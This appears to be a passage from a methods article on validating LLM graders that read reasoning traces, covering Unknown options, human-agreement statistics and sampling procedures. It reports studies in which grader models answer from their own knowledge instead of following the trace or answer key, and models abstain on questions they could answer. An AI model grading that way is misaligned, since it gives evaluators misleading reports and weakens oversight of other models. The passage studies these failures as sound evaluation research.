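| World Bank trace | 55%, barely | Unknown | Inconclusive |

We can't know which instruction the grader followed on any given trace, and it may have followed different ones on different traces. The lion example probably pushes it towards E. The simplest fix would be to delete the opening's advice about weak and ambiguous support, or to remove only the word "ambiguous" from it.

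### What happens when models get an Unknown option

Even a well-defined Unknown option could make grading worse if models choose it merely because it is available. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports ten experiments on this problem, and its current version tests models from 2026. The models answer questions rather than grade traces, so the results apply to graders only by analogy.

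The main comparison uses DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on six sets of 500 questions. In FLD and FOLIO, the model gets a list of facts and has to decide whether a statement is true or false. The other sets contain exam questions with four options. Every question has a correct answer other than Unknown. The table averages the three models' published results.

| Question set | Format | Accuracy without Unknown | Accuracy with Unknown | Chose Unknown |
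|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLD (formal logic) | True or false | 72.3% | 43.4% | 50.1% |
| FOLIO (logic in everyday language) | True or false | 86.4% | 75.5% | 19.0% |
| ARC (science) | Four options | 97.0% | 96.9% | 0.5% |
| MedQA (medicine) | Four options | 91.4% | 88.9% | 1.4% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | Four options | 85.1% | 84.8% | 1.9% |
| LogiQA (logical reasoning) | Four options | 64.6% | 62.5% | 5.5% |

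Accuracy fell by 19.8 points on the true-or-false questions and by 1.2 on the others. The worst case was GPT-5.4 nano on FLD, where accuracy dropped from 61.9% to 23.2% and the model chose Unknown 69.4% of the time. Difficulty alone can't explain the gap between formats, because LogiQA was much harder for these models than FOLIO, but they chose Unknown less than a third as often on it.

Ling and colleagues then looked for the cause. Replacing the words True, False and Unknown with the letters A, B and C changed the abstention rate by at most 6.3 points. Moving Unknown to a different place in the list changed the rate by at most 4.1 points, and adjusting the temperature changed it by at most 7.4 points.

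Renaming the option hardly mattered. "Indeterminate" and "I don't know" worked about as well as "Unknown", and so did "Triangular" and "Cerulean", which lowered the rate by 6.2 points at most. One model wrote that it would "go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty". The researchers conclude that the extra option itself is the trigger, not its name.

That conclusion is too strong. The model was still asked whether the statement was "true, false, or undetermined", whatever the third option was called. If it judged the statement undetermined, "Cerulean" was the only label left to choose. To show that the label's meaning is irrelevant, the experiment would also have to remove "undetermined" from the instructions. It does show that the label's name matters little when the surrounding text makes its purpose obvious.

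The same wording makes the two formats harder to compare. On the four-option questions, the researchers added "E. Unknown" to the list but didn't change the instructions. On the true-or-false questions, they also told the model that "undetermined" was a possible verdict. Part of the 19.8-point drop could therefore come from that added instruction.

The option also means something different in the two formats. In a logic puzzle, "undetermined" is a claim that the facts neither prove nor disprove the statement. In a medical exam, "Unknown" mostly means that the model doesn't have the answer. When Ling and colleagues asked models why they had abstained on the logic questions, the models' explanations cited the question rather than their own ability in 94.6% to 100% of cases. The researchers see this as a failure of self-knowledge, but a model would give the same explanation if it had made an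 ordinary logical mistake and wrongly concluded that the statement was undetermined.

To test whether the models could have answered the questions they skipped, the researchers continued each conversation without the Unknown option. The models got 66.1% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If they knew the answer to a share α of these questions and guessed on the rest, then α + (1 − α)/2 = 0.661, so α is about 32%.

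Ling and colleagues call this a strict lower bound on the share of abstentions where the model had the answer. But besides removing an option, the follow-up message told the model to "pay more attention and avoid mistakes" and said that the question could be reasoned out. Some of the 32% may therefore be answers the models found only on a second attempt, with a strong hint that an answer existed. Even with this help, GPT-5.4 nano scored 52.5% on FLD, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

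Several other results suggest that the abstentions aren't random. When the researchers repeated the skipped questions three times, the models chose Unknown every time on 66.1% of them. The models also abstained more on problems that needed longer proofs, though the rate could exceed 20% even for proofs of one to three steps. They could tell when Unknown was the correct answer, though not very well, choosing it on 85.1% of those questions and 34.5% of the others.

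How often a model abstains also depends on its training and size. Among Google's Gemma 4 models, the versions trained to follow instructions abstained more than the versions without that training at the two smallest sizes, but the gap had largely closed at the two largest. In Olmo 3 7B, adding UNKNOWN to the prompt raised that word's probability mainly in the last 8 of 33 layers, and the rise was biggest in the version trained on example responses. A word becomes more likely whenever the prompt offers it, so only the difference between versions is informative.

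A partner company hosted the three commercial models on its own hardware, and the researchers say this made their performance very different from that of the public versions. This is a serious caveat for all the figures on these models, and the researchers were still looking into the difference.

### A trace reader inside the experiments

In one experiment, Ling and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small model trained to judge whether one text supports or contradicts another, to infer the answer from each trace. It failed to recover the correct answer from 34.4% of traces written without the Unknown option and 37.0% of those written with it. Because accuracy fell by about 20 points when the option was added, the researchers argue that the reasoning mostly survives and that the model writing the trace overrides it at the end.

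The traces that ended in Unknown don't support this very well. DeBERTa classified 40.6% of them as reaching the correct answer, 37.4% as reaching the opposite answer, and the remaining 22.1% as reaching no conclusion. When it found a conclusion, it was correct at about the rate of chance, as the paper acknowledges. It also split long traces into pieces and used the piece with the strongest evidence for true or false. This is close to forced choice, so it will tend to find a conclusion in an inconclusive trace.

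A published example shows how this can go wrong. The given facts are that Jack is an employee or a wage earner, that employees are wage earners and wage earners are human, and that Jack is either a human or a phone. The statement to judge is that Jack is a thing and an iPhone. The correct answer is False, because Jack must be human and so isn't a phone. GPT-5.4 nano argues in its trace only that nothing forces Jack to be an iPhone, since he could be a human, and it answers "Uncertain".

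DeBERTa classified this trace as supporting False, and the researchers agreed when they checked it by hand. But a statement can fail to follow from the facts without being false. The trace has no step concluding that Jack can't be a phone, so as written it supports "Uncertain", which is what the model answered. Anyone who knows that the correct answer is False can supply the missing step without noticing.

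In the other published example, the trace written without the Unknown option links five facts to prove that "Kendra is presidential". The trace written with the option misses this chain, concludes that the statement can't be derived, and answers Unknown. The option seems to have affected the reasoning itself, and a grader that chose Unknown would be reading the trace correctly.

### Would a grader overuse Unknown?

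The prompt from Ovalle and colleagues looks most like the exam questions, with four options and "E. Unknown" at the end, and the models rarely abstained on those questions. But the grader's task is closer to the logic puzzles, because the grader has to decide what a text supports and its instructions describe when the text supports no particular answer. It isn't clear which similarity matters more, so we can't tell from the experiments whether graders overuse Unknown.

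An evaluator could test the Unknown option directly with little effort by grading traces that people agree are clear, with and without the option, and counting how many grades change to Unknown. Repeating this with inconclusive traces would show whether graders use the option when they should.

Arcuschin and colleagues also tested an "N/A" option, again for models answering questions rather than grading. They had counted pairs of reversed questions on which a model systematically leaned towards the same answer, even though the correct answers are opposite. Allowing "N/A" when neither yes nor no was clearly correct reduced the share of such pairs for four of five models, but the option is evidently not enough to stop a model from rationalizing. The share fell from 7.42% to 4.76% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only from 13.49% to 12.81% for GPT-4o mini, and it rose slightly for Claude 3.7 Sonnet,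 from 1.84% to 2.01%.

Survey researchers have argued for decades about a similar option, "don't know". It may spare people from inventing opinions, but it may also let them skip the effort of working out what they think. In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, Krosnick and colleagues (2002) analysed nine experiments in three household surveys. People chose the option more often when they had little education, put in little effort, or were answering questions late in the survey. Leaving it out did not make the reported opinions less consistent over time.

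This is a reason to be suspicious of Unknowns on long or tedious traces, but not to remove the option. People asked for an opinion usually have some leaning to report, but a truncated trace may not point to any answer, and a grader without an Unknown option would then have to make one up. Anthropic's January 2026 advice on evaluating AI agents also recommends letting graders decline to judge when they lack enough information.

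### A usable set of labels

The labels below distinguish cases where the trace is inconclusive from cases where the grader is unsure. They are a proposal based on the problems above, and nobody has yet tested them as a set.

| Label | Definition |
|---|---|
| A, B, C or D | The trace favours this option over all the others, either directly or by ruling the others out. Use it even if the reasoning is wrong or hedged. |
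| OTHER | The trace reaches an answer that isn't among the options. |
| SEVERAL | The trace backs two or more options and doesn't prefer one. List them. |
| NONE | The trace doesn't back any answer. It may stop early, ask for more information, refuse, or reject the question. |
| CANNOT TELL | You can't work out which of the labels above is right, and you would expect your best guess to be wrong more than 30% of the time. |

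The 30% corresponds to a *c* of 0.3, and evaluators should change it if they use a different *c*. The 30% applies only to CANNOT TELL. If more than one of the other labels seems to fit, the grader should use whichever comes first in the table. The World Bank trace therefore gets SEVERAL, with 40% and 55% listed, even though it contains a request for more data. The lion trace gets A instead of the E it has in the original prompt.

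A grader that picks a letter should also record whether the support for it is weak or clear. An evaluator who requires sufficient evidence can then exclude the weak cases without regrading everything.

Traces marked CANNOT TELL should go to a stronger grader or a person, preferably with the untranslated text. The people who label traces to check the grader should get the same definitions it does, including the 30% threshold, or they will apply their own.

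## Measuring agreement with human graders when Unknown is allowed

Definitions like these help only if a grader applies them the way people do. To check this, evaluators have people label some of the traces the grader labeled, then compare the two sets of labels. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of traces on which the labels match.

Raw agreement can be high for bad reasons. If 90% of the traces argue for option B, a grader that always answers B will match people on 90% of them without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement with this formula:

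κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the raw agreement and *p*ₑ is the chance agreement, which is the product of the two raters' shares for each label, summed over all labels. People choose B 90% of the time and the lazy grader chooses it 100% of the time, so *p*ₑ is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and kappa is 0.

### An invented example

Suppose, in a made-up example, that people label 100 traces and find that 20 point to each of A, B, C and D and 20 are inconclusive. A forced-choice grader matches people on 72 of the 80 conclusive traces. It gets all 20 inconclusive traces wrong because it has to name an option for each. Raw agreement is 72%. Chance agreement is 20%, because people used each of the five labels for a fifth of the traces, so kappa is (0.72 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.65.

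With an Unknown option, the grader chooses Unknown for 15 of the 20 inconclusive traces, but also for 8 conclusive traces that it used to read correctly. It now matches people on 72 + 15 − 8 = 79 traces, and kappa rises to 0.74. A grader that overuses the option might choose Unknown for 19 inconclusive traces and for 22 conclusive traces that it used to read correctly. It would then match people on 69 traces with a kappa of 0.61, which is worse than having no Unknown option.

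So the Unknown option raises agreement only if the grader marks more inconclusive traces Unknown than conclusive traces it would otherwise have read correctly. Marking a conclusive trace Unknown doesn't change agreement if the grader would have misread it, since both answers are wrong.

The table assumes that the 8 misread traces keep their wrong letters.

| Grader | Matches | Kappa | Inconclusive traces caught | Unknowns that people agree with | Agreement when it names a letter |
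|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 72 | 0.65 | 0 of 20 | None given | 72 of 100 (72%) |
| Moderate use of Unknown | 79 | 0.74 | 15 of 20 | 15 of 23 (65%) | 64 of 77 (83%) |
| Overuse of Unknown | 69 | 0.61 | 19 of 20 | 19 of 41 (46%) | 50 of 59 (85%) |

Which of these graders scores best depends on which traces the evaluator counts. If all traces count, the grader that uses Unknown moderately scores best. If only the traces for which the grader named a letter count, the grader that overuses Unknown scores slightly higher than the others. If the evaluator drops the 20 inconclusive traces, the forced-choice grader scores best, with 72 out of 80 (90%), compared with 80% for moderate use and 62.5% for overuse. Evaluators can easily make this last mistake by accident, because discarding traces without a clear human answer looks like ordinary data cleaning.

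The benefit of Unknown also depends on how common inconclusive traces are. The moderate grader catches 75% of them but loses correct readings on 10% of the conclusive traces. If only 10 of the 100 traces were inconclusive, it would catch 7 or 8 and lose 9 correct readings, so agreement would fall slightly. Adding the option lowers agreement whenever fewer than about 12% of traces are inconclusive, even though the grader uses it just as well. That isn't a good reason to remove it, because a forced-choice grader misses every inconclusive trace, and those may be the ones the evaluator is looking for.

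### Forcing people to choose as well

The evaluator could also remove the "inconclusive" option for the human graders, which would probably raise agreement. Suppose each of the 20 inconclusive traces supports two options equally, and the human graders and the LLM grader each pick one of the two at random. They would match on about 10 of these traces, for a total of 82. That is more than the 79 matches with Unknown, but the extra matches would be due to chance.

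In practice, raters don't choose at random. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study what happens when a rater finds more than one rating reasonable but has to choose one. All the ratings a rater finds reasonable make up what they call a response set. For the World Bank trace, a sensible response set is 40% and 55%.

A forced choice doesn't show a rater's response set, meaning all the answers the rater found reasonable. If half the raters pick 40% and half pick 55%, they may all have found both answers reasonable, or each may have found only their own pick reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that response sets can't be recovered from forced choices unless the task is "fully specified", meaning that raters have a label for every case and instructions on when to use it. For a yes-or-no question, this requires a "Maybe"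 option and a rule to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

They tested the consequences on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity and factual consistency, with eight commercial models as graders. The models resolved ties very differently. On the fluency of summaries, models that picked the negative rating under forced choice would also have accepted the positive one 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the model. Choosing a grader by its forced-choice agreement with people could therefore select a worse one. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by that measure, but its decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than those of Mistral Small, which ranked second to last.

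The people in these datasets had given only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often those people would have accepted a second rating, and tried a range of values taken from the models' behaviour. The results show that forced choice can lead to picking a bad grader under plausible assumptions, but not how often this happens with real people.

A single Unknown label doesn't fully solve the problem for four-option questions. Of the 15 possible response sets, 4 contain one option and 11 contain several, and Unknown covers all 11. If a person reads a trace as supporting 40% and 55% and the grader reads it as supporting 25% and 75%, both choose Unknown and count as agreeing. Having both list the options, as the SEVERAL label requires, would reveal the disagreement.

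With lists, an evaluator can also give partial credit. Guerdan and colleagues recommend mean squared error, which for one person and one grader is the average number of options per trace that only one of them listed. If the person lists 40% and 55% for a trace, raw agreement treats a grader that lists only 55% and a grader that lists only 25% as equally wrong, but their squared errors are 1 and 3.

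### Grading with and without abstention

Neither Ovalle and colleagues nor Arcuschin and colleagues report grading the same traces with and without an Unknown option, so their figures can't show how much the option helps or hurts. Guerdan and colleagues' work doesn't involve reasoning traces.

The closest study covers a different task, choosing the better of two texts. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) let a grader abstain when its confidence falls below a threshold. The evaluator sets this threshold using comparisons that people have already labelled, starting with a very strict one and lowering it step by step. The evaluator stops before the upper end of a confidence interval for the rate of disagreement with people gets too high. The upper end is used because the observed rate could be low by luck.

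They aimed for 90% agreement with people on a set of summaries and repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of the data, using 500 comparisons in each to set the threshold. GPT-4 never reached 90% when it had to judge every pair. The full method, which tries two cheaper models before GPT-4, reached the target in 90.8% of the runs, but it judged only 55.7% of the pairs and abstained on the rest.

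Simply having GPT-4 abstain when its confidence was below 0.9 worked much worse, reaching 90% agreement in only 42% of runs. The models were overconfident. Jung and colleagues got better confidence estimates by showing the model examples of different people's preferences, asking it several times and averaging the results. For GPT-4 on the summaries, this cut the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from about 0.20 to 0.04. A trace grader could be overconfident in the same way and choose CANNOT TELL too rarely.

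These results apply to CANNOT TELL but not to SEVERAL or NONE. Abstaining is never the correct answer in this setup, and it removes a pair from the calculation, as in the last column of the table above. SEVERAL and NONE can be correct, and should count as a match when they are.

### How well the grader in *Beg to Differ* matched people

Ovalle and colleagues had two people label each trace in their validation sample. The two inferred the same answer for 80% of traces (kappa 0.7), and the grader matched their consensus on 62.5% (kappa 0.53).

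That comparison covers only 24 traces, so the grader matched people on 15. The 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate is about 43% to 79%, and kappa could be anywhere from roughly 0.3 to 0.8. The data are compatible with the strong correlation with human judgment that the researchers report, but also with a grader that disagrees with people more often than it agrees.

The 62.5% is also probably too high, because the researchers excluded traces on which the two people disagreed. Those are likely to be the hard ones, including borderline cases between an answer and "inconclusive". The 80% agreement between the two people includes those traces, so the two percentages aren't comparable. If the two people agreed on 24 of 30 traces, the grader matched them on 15 of those and could match at most one person on each of the other 6. Its average agreement with a single person across all 30 traces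 would therefore be between 50%, if it matched neither person on any of the 6, and 60%, if it matched one of them on all 6.

The figure of 30 is a guess, because the published numbers don't quite add up. The researchers collected 72 annotations, with two people per trace, which should mean 36 traces. But 80% of 36 is about 29, not 24. A total of 30 traces would fit exactly. Annotators agreed on whether the reasoning was coherent 69.7% of the time, which doesn't fit 36 traces either but does fit 23 out of 33. Perhaps some annotations were incomplete, so that 33 traces had two usable coherence labels and 30 had two usable answers. Or perhaps traces that both people marked "inconclusive" were excluded. That would be more serious, because the 62.5% would then not measure whether the grader recognizes inconclusive traces. The paper mentions only disagreements as a reason for exclusion, so missing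 annotations seem more likely.

Ovalle and colleagues don't publish a table of the people's labels against the grader's, so we can't tell how many of the 9 mismatches involved Unknown. Some may come from the different thresholds in the two sets of instructions. The kappas may be too imprecise to help. Working backwards from them gives a chance agreement of about 33% between the two people and 20% between the grader and the consensus, which could happen if people used one label heavily, such as "inconclusive", and the grader used it less. But if the kappa of 0.7 is rounded to one decimal place, the chance agreement between the people could be anything from 20% to 43%, so the two figures might not differ at all.

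### Why another study reports near-perfect agreement

Arcuschin and colleagues compared their grader's labels with a person's on 300 responses and got a kappa of 0.994. The person and the grader each labelled 139 responses YES. One of them labelled 139 NO and 22 REFUSED or UNKNOWN, and the other labelled 138 NO and 23 REFUSED or UNKNOWN, but it isn't clear which was which. With these counts, a kappa of 0.994 means they disagreed on exactly one response.

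They therefore agreed on 22 of the 23 responses that either of them put in the refused or unknown category. This shows that a language model can recognize a response without a clear answer, at least when most of the other responses state theirs. The gap between 0.994 and 0.53 can't be attributed solely to having to infer the answer, because the two studies differ in almost every other way too.

A third study helps a bit with the comparison. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) gave models maths problems, many of them unsolvable, and had a grader decide whether each response treated its problem as solvable. Two of the researchers labelled 100 traces using the same criterion as the grader.

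| | Ovalle and colleagues | Arcuschin and colleagues | Xiros and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to label | Trace without the final answer | Whole response, usually with a stated answer | Whole response |
| Language | English, partly through translation | English | English |
| Labels | A to D, Unknown | YES, NO, refused or unknown | Solved, unsolvable |
| Grader | Llama 4 Scout | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
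| People | Two per trace, only where they agreed | One of the researchers | Two of the researchers |
| Traces compared | 24 | 300 | 100 |
| Kappa, grader and people | 0.53 | 0.994 | 0.94 with each person |

Llama 3.3 70B isn't an especially strong model, but it agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with each other (0.96). So a high kappa doesn't require a top grader if the task is easy enough. The instructions in Xiros and colleagues also cover almost every case. Any response that doesn't end by concluding that the problem is unsolvable counts as "solved", including partial solutions and failed attempts. This makes an Unknown label unnecessary, but it works only because the researchers just wanted to know whether each response reached that conclusion. A similar rule for exam questions would have to assign every undecided trace to one of the four options.

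The best evidence that agreement falls when labels require more judgment comes from another part of the study by Arcuschin and colleagues. They had a grader sort 227 pairs of questions by how the model had contradicted itself, for example by changing the facts or switching arguments. Kappa with human labels was about 0.50 for flipping the answer, 0.38 for changing facts, 0.21 for switching arguments, and about zero for the leftover category, "other". This agreement is mediocre or worse, whereas the same researchers found near-perfect agreement on the same kind of responses when the labels required less judgment.

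Inferring a missing answer probably accounts, then, for some of the low agreement in *Beg to Differ*, but we can't say how much. A simple test would be to take the 300 responses that Arcuschin and colleagues labelled, remove the stated answers, and have the same grader and a new group of people label them again.

### Why Unknown needs its own scores

Even a precise overall figure can hide a grader's very poor performance on the one label that matters. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, planted hints in questions and used a grader, gpt-oss-20b, to check whether the traces acknowledged that the hint had influenced the answer. The grader matched their hand labels on 80% of 100 traces.

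That sounds decent. But its precision was 36% and its recall was 31%, which together with the accuracy imply the following counts:

| | People: acknowledged | People: not acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: acknowledged | 5 | 9 |
| Grader: not acknowledged | 11 | 75 |

The grader found 5 of the 16 traces that acknowledged the hint, and 9 of its 14 positive labels were false alarms. A grader that always answered "not acknowledged" would have been right 84% of the time. Kappa, at about 0.22, is more informative than accuracy here, but it doesn't distinguish missed cases from false alarms.

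Switching to GPT-4o, a better model, fixed only one of these problems. It was right on 87% of the same traces and had a precision of 80%, but the published rates imply that it found only 4 of the 16, one fewer than gpt-oss-20b. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would think the problem was mostly solved. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the missed cases affected their conclusions by repeating the analysis on traces that didn't mention the hint at all, and the overall pattern held.

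Unknown will often be a rare label too, so it needs its own precision and recall. Precision is the share of the grader's Unknowns that people also call inconclusive, and recall is the share of traces people call inconclusive that the grader marks Unknown.

Rare labels also make agreement between people hard to measure. Arcuschin and colleagues had two people mark 400 questions as clear or ambiguous. The two agreed on 98.3%, but kappa was only 0.453. The researchers attribute the low kappa to the imbalance between the labels and prefer Gwet's AC1, which was 0.982. This is reasonable for their purpose, which was to show that few questions were ambiguous. But of the 10 questions that at least one person marked as ambiguous, both marked only 3. The low kappa is therefore more accurate for anyone who needs to know which questions are ambiguous.

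Precision and recall can be misleading when a label is common. In the same study, the grader detected whether a pair showed any of three kinds of contradiction with a precision of 88% and a recall of 98%. The researchers call it very reliable, but kappa was 0.34. Together, these figures imply that humans labelled about 85% of the pairs as showing such a contradiction. Labelling every pair as positive would therefore have given almost the same result, with a precision of 85% and a recall of 100%.

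### A validation procedure

Human graders and the LLM grader should get the same instructions and the same text, including any translation. The easiest way to do this is to have people work from the grader's prompt, as Xiros and colleagues did. It helps to try the instructions on about 20 traces first and rewrite whatever confuses people. Those traces shouldn't be part of the final sample, because the evaluator has adapted the instructions to them.

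A random sample is fine for estimating overall agreement, but it may contain very few inconclusive traces. The evaluator should therefore grade everything first, then sample separately from the traces marked Unknown and those given a letter. Checking only the Unknowns would miss inconclusive traces that the grader gave a letter. Arcuschin and colleagues, for example, reviewed 17 maths solutions that their grader had flagged for an illogical shortcut and confirmed 14. That gives a precision of 82%, but it doesn't measure how many shortcuts the grader missed.

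Suppose a grader marks 500 of 10,000 traces as Unknown. People check 100 of these and agree that 70 are inconclusive, which suggests 350 in total. They also check 200 of the 9,500 traces that the grader gave a letter and find that 4 are inconclusive, which suggests another 190. Precision is then 70% and recall is 350 / (350 + 190), or about 65%. Pooling the 300 checked traces would give a recall of 70 / 74, or 95%, which is far too high. The 65% estimate depends heavily on the 4 inconclusive traces with letters. The 95% interval for 4 out of 200 runs from 0.8% to 5%, so recall could be anywhere from about 42% to 83%. To narrow this range, the evaluator should mostly check more traces with letters.

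The sample should also cover each language and include enough traces without a leaked answer to report those separately.

If true agreement is around 80%, a random sample of 24 traces gives a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The margin falls to about 8 points with 100 traces and 5 with 250. These sample sizes apply to each group the evaluator reports on, so 250 traces spread over six languages are too few to estimate agreement precisely for any one language.

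At least two people should label every trace independently. They shouldn't see the grader's label, the model's final answer or the answer key, since any of these could influence what they find in the reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues finished the human labels for the 227 pairs before they built the grader, so the labelers couldn't have seen its labels, though they could see the correct answers. Arcuschin and colleagues don't mention blinding for the 300 responses.

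Traces on which people disagree should stay in the results. The evaluator can compare the grader with each person separately, then compare the people with each other on the same traces, which avoids the mismatch in *Beg to Differ*. People can also review their disagreements with the grader, because the grader is sometimes right. Arcuschin and colleagues did this and found several flipped answers that the people had missed. But the evaluator should report the agreement from before this review, since people who know what the grader chose may come round to its view.

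The full table of human labels against grader labels, with a row and a column for every label, is the most useful thing to publish. Readers can use it to calculate raw agreement, kappa, precision and recall, and to see whether the mismatches involve Unknown or two different answer letters.

Finally, the evaluator can run the missing experiment by grading the validation traces a second time without the Unknown option. In the invented example, the option raised the number of traces on which the grader matched people from 72 to 79 out of 100, gaining 15 matches and losing 8. If the option made no real difference, a split at least that lopsided would still turn up about one time in five, so the rise would be weak evidence that Unknown helps. With the same proportions, the evaluator would need around 370 traces for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

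## When the grader answers from its own knowledge

A validation sample shows how often a grader disagrees with people, but not why. The grader may sometimes answer from its own knowledge instead of reporting the answer the trace reaches. Overall agreement is a poor measure of how often this happens, because when the model being graded is right and its trace is clear, the trace and the grader's knowledge lead to the same option. A grader that ignored the trace would still choose the correct label in those cases.

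A grader that uses outside knowledge can make two kinds of error. It can fill in details missing from a vague trace, for example by answering 75% for the World Bank trace, which doesn't contain that figure. It can also correct a wrong answer that is clearly implied by a trace. If the reasoning in a trace is that whales are fish because they live in the sea, the grader should infer "fish", but it may answer the question itself and return "mammal".

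### Why this flatters right answers

Suppose people have read 2,000 traces and found every one inconclusive. The model got the question right in 1,000 cases and wrong in the other 1,000. A grader that read the traces properly would mark all 2,000 Unknown.

This grader instead answers from memory for half of the traces in each group and marks the rest Unknown. When the model's answer is right, the grader's remembered answer matches it 90% of the time, because both have learned the subject. The match rate drops to 20% when the model's answer is wrong, because the two match only if the grader makes the same mistake.

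| | Behind right answers | Behind wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive traces | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Marked Unknown | 500 | 500 |
| Answered from memory, different from the model | 50 | 400 |
| Flagged as unsupported | 550 | 900 |
| Missed | 450 | 100 |

The reasoning was equally poor in both groups, but the evaluator would report that 55% of right answers and 90% of wrong answers lack support, and would probably conclude that the model reasons better when it is right. If the grader answers a share *g* of the inconclusive traces from memory, the false gap is *g* times the difference between the two match rates, here 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.2), or 35 percentage points. A grader that does this on only 10% of inconclusive traces still creates a gap of 7 points.

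The gap widens if the grader also replaces the conclusions of clear traces with its own answers. Suppose each group gains 1,000 clear traces, all supporting the model's answer, and the grader does this on 10% of them. At the same match rates, it wrongly flags 10 of these traces behind right answers and 80 behind wrong ones.

The grader misses unsupported traces when it completes them and counts supported traces as unsupported when it corrects them, so the two errors partly cancel out in the overall rate. They add up in a comparison of right and wrong answers, which Ovalle and colleagues also make. That comparison can therefore be wrong even when the overall rate looks about right.

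### Graders that overrule the answer key

The best measurements of this habit come from a related task, in which the grader compares a model's answer with an answer key. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the key's answers with false ones and checked whether graders still followed the key.

Each question comes with a true reference answer, a false one, and two candidate answers, one agreeing with each reference. This gives four pairs of reference and candidate. The grader sees the question and one pair, and should mark the candidate correct if it agrees with the reference, even if the reference is false.

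The researchers made the false references mainly in two ways. A random swap takes an answer of the same type from elsewhere in the dataset, and a plausible swap uses a mistake, written by GPT-5, that a person might make. For a question about who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup, the true answer is Gianluigi Buffon, the plausible swap is another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, and the random swap is Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. The researchers kept a plausible swap only if all the graders had rejected it as wrong.

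They tested 13 graders (three GPT models, three Llama models and seven Qwen models) on questions from four datasets. There were about 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open, PopQA and SciQ, and about 450 from FreshQA. SciQ contains science questions, and FreshQA includes facts that change over time. The main measure is an accuracy gap:

gap = accuracy with true references − accuracy with false references

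Each accuracy gives the two candidates equal weight. A gap of zero means the grader follows the key equally well whether or not the key is true. The table shows selected results on SciQ, where most graders did worst.

| Grader | Accuracy, true references | Accuracy, random swaps | Gap, random swaps | Gap, plausible swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 48.7 | 22.0 |
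| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 44.3 | 16.5 |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 40.0 | 10.4 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 2.3 | 1.3 |

These are large failures on a trivial task. If the key and the candidate's answer are both "Joyce John II", the grader only has to match the names.

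GPT-4o wasn't guessing, even though its accuracy was near 50%. Lee and colleagues also publish the results separately for each candidate. The table below compares these results with those of three hypothetical graders, again for random swaps on SciQ.

| Grader | Right when the candidate agrees with the false reference | Right when the candidate gives the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the key | 100% | 100% |
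| Ignores the key and answers from memory | 0% | 0% |
| Calls everything incorrect | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking version | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 91.8% |

When the reference answer was false, GPT-4o marked nearly everything incorrect, rejecting the false answer but mostly rejecting the true one too. Llama 3.3 70B came closest of the four to grading from memory. The small Qwen thinking model usually accepted the false answer when it matched the reference, but it also accepted the true answer 76% of the time, even though that answer contradicted the reference.

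Trace graders could also fail in different ways. One that behaves like GPT-4o might mark a trace Unknown even though it clearly points to a false answer, because the grader rejects the false option but also detects that the trace doesn't support the true one. A search for traces that the grader "corrected" to the right answer would miss these errors.

### Is knowledge really the cause?

Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to conflict between the reference and the grader's own knowledge, and several of their results fit this explanation. The gap was much larger when the false reference was a famous person rather than an obscure one. On FreshQA, it was smaller for facts that change quickly, which a grader is less likely to have firmly memorized.

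They also tested NQ-Open questions where the grader disagreed with the true reference, using the grader's own answer as the swapped reference. The gap fell to nearly zero. This supports their explanation less than it might seem, because here the true reference contradicts the grader. If graders simply trusted themselves, they should have done worse with the true references than with the swapped ones, not about equally well. Perhaps the graders were unsure of their own answers, or recognized the right answer once they saw it.

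The random swaps are absurd as well as false. One gives the number of University of California campuses as 126. Graders also knew that the plausible swaps were false, but these caused much smaller gaps, so the size of the gap depends on how absurd the answer looks as well as on whether the grader knows it is false. The plausible swaps are the better guide for multiple-choice exams, since exam writers try to make the wrong options believable. Even with plausible swaps, GPT-4o has a gap of 22 points.

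### Do stronger graders do better?

Lee and colleagues say that the problem persists as model capacity increases, and they call it a fundamental limitation. The evidence supports them if capacity means the number of parameters. Qwen-3-30B did slightly worse than Qwen-3-4B on the SciQ random swaps, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 did worst of all 13 graders.

But their own results suggest that capability more broadly does help. GPT-5 lost 2.3 points on those swaps, and its largest loss on any dataset with either kind of swap was 2.8. The thinking version of Qwen-3-30B lost 13.8 points, while the ordinary version lost 49.3. Training a model to reason before it answers seems to help a lot, at least if the model is big enough. The thinking version of the 4B model still lost 40.0 points.

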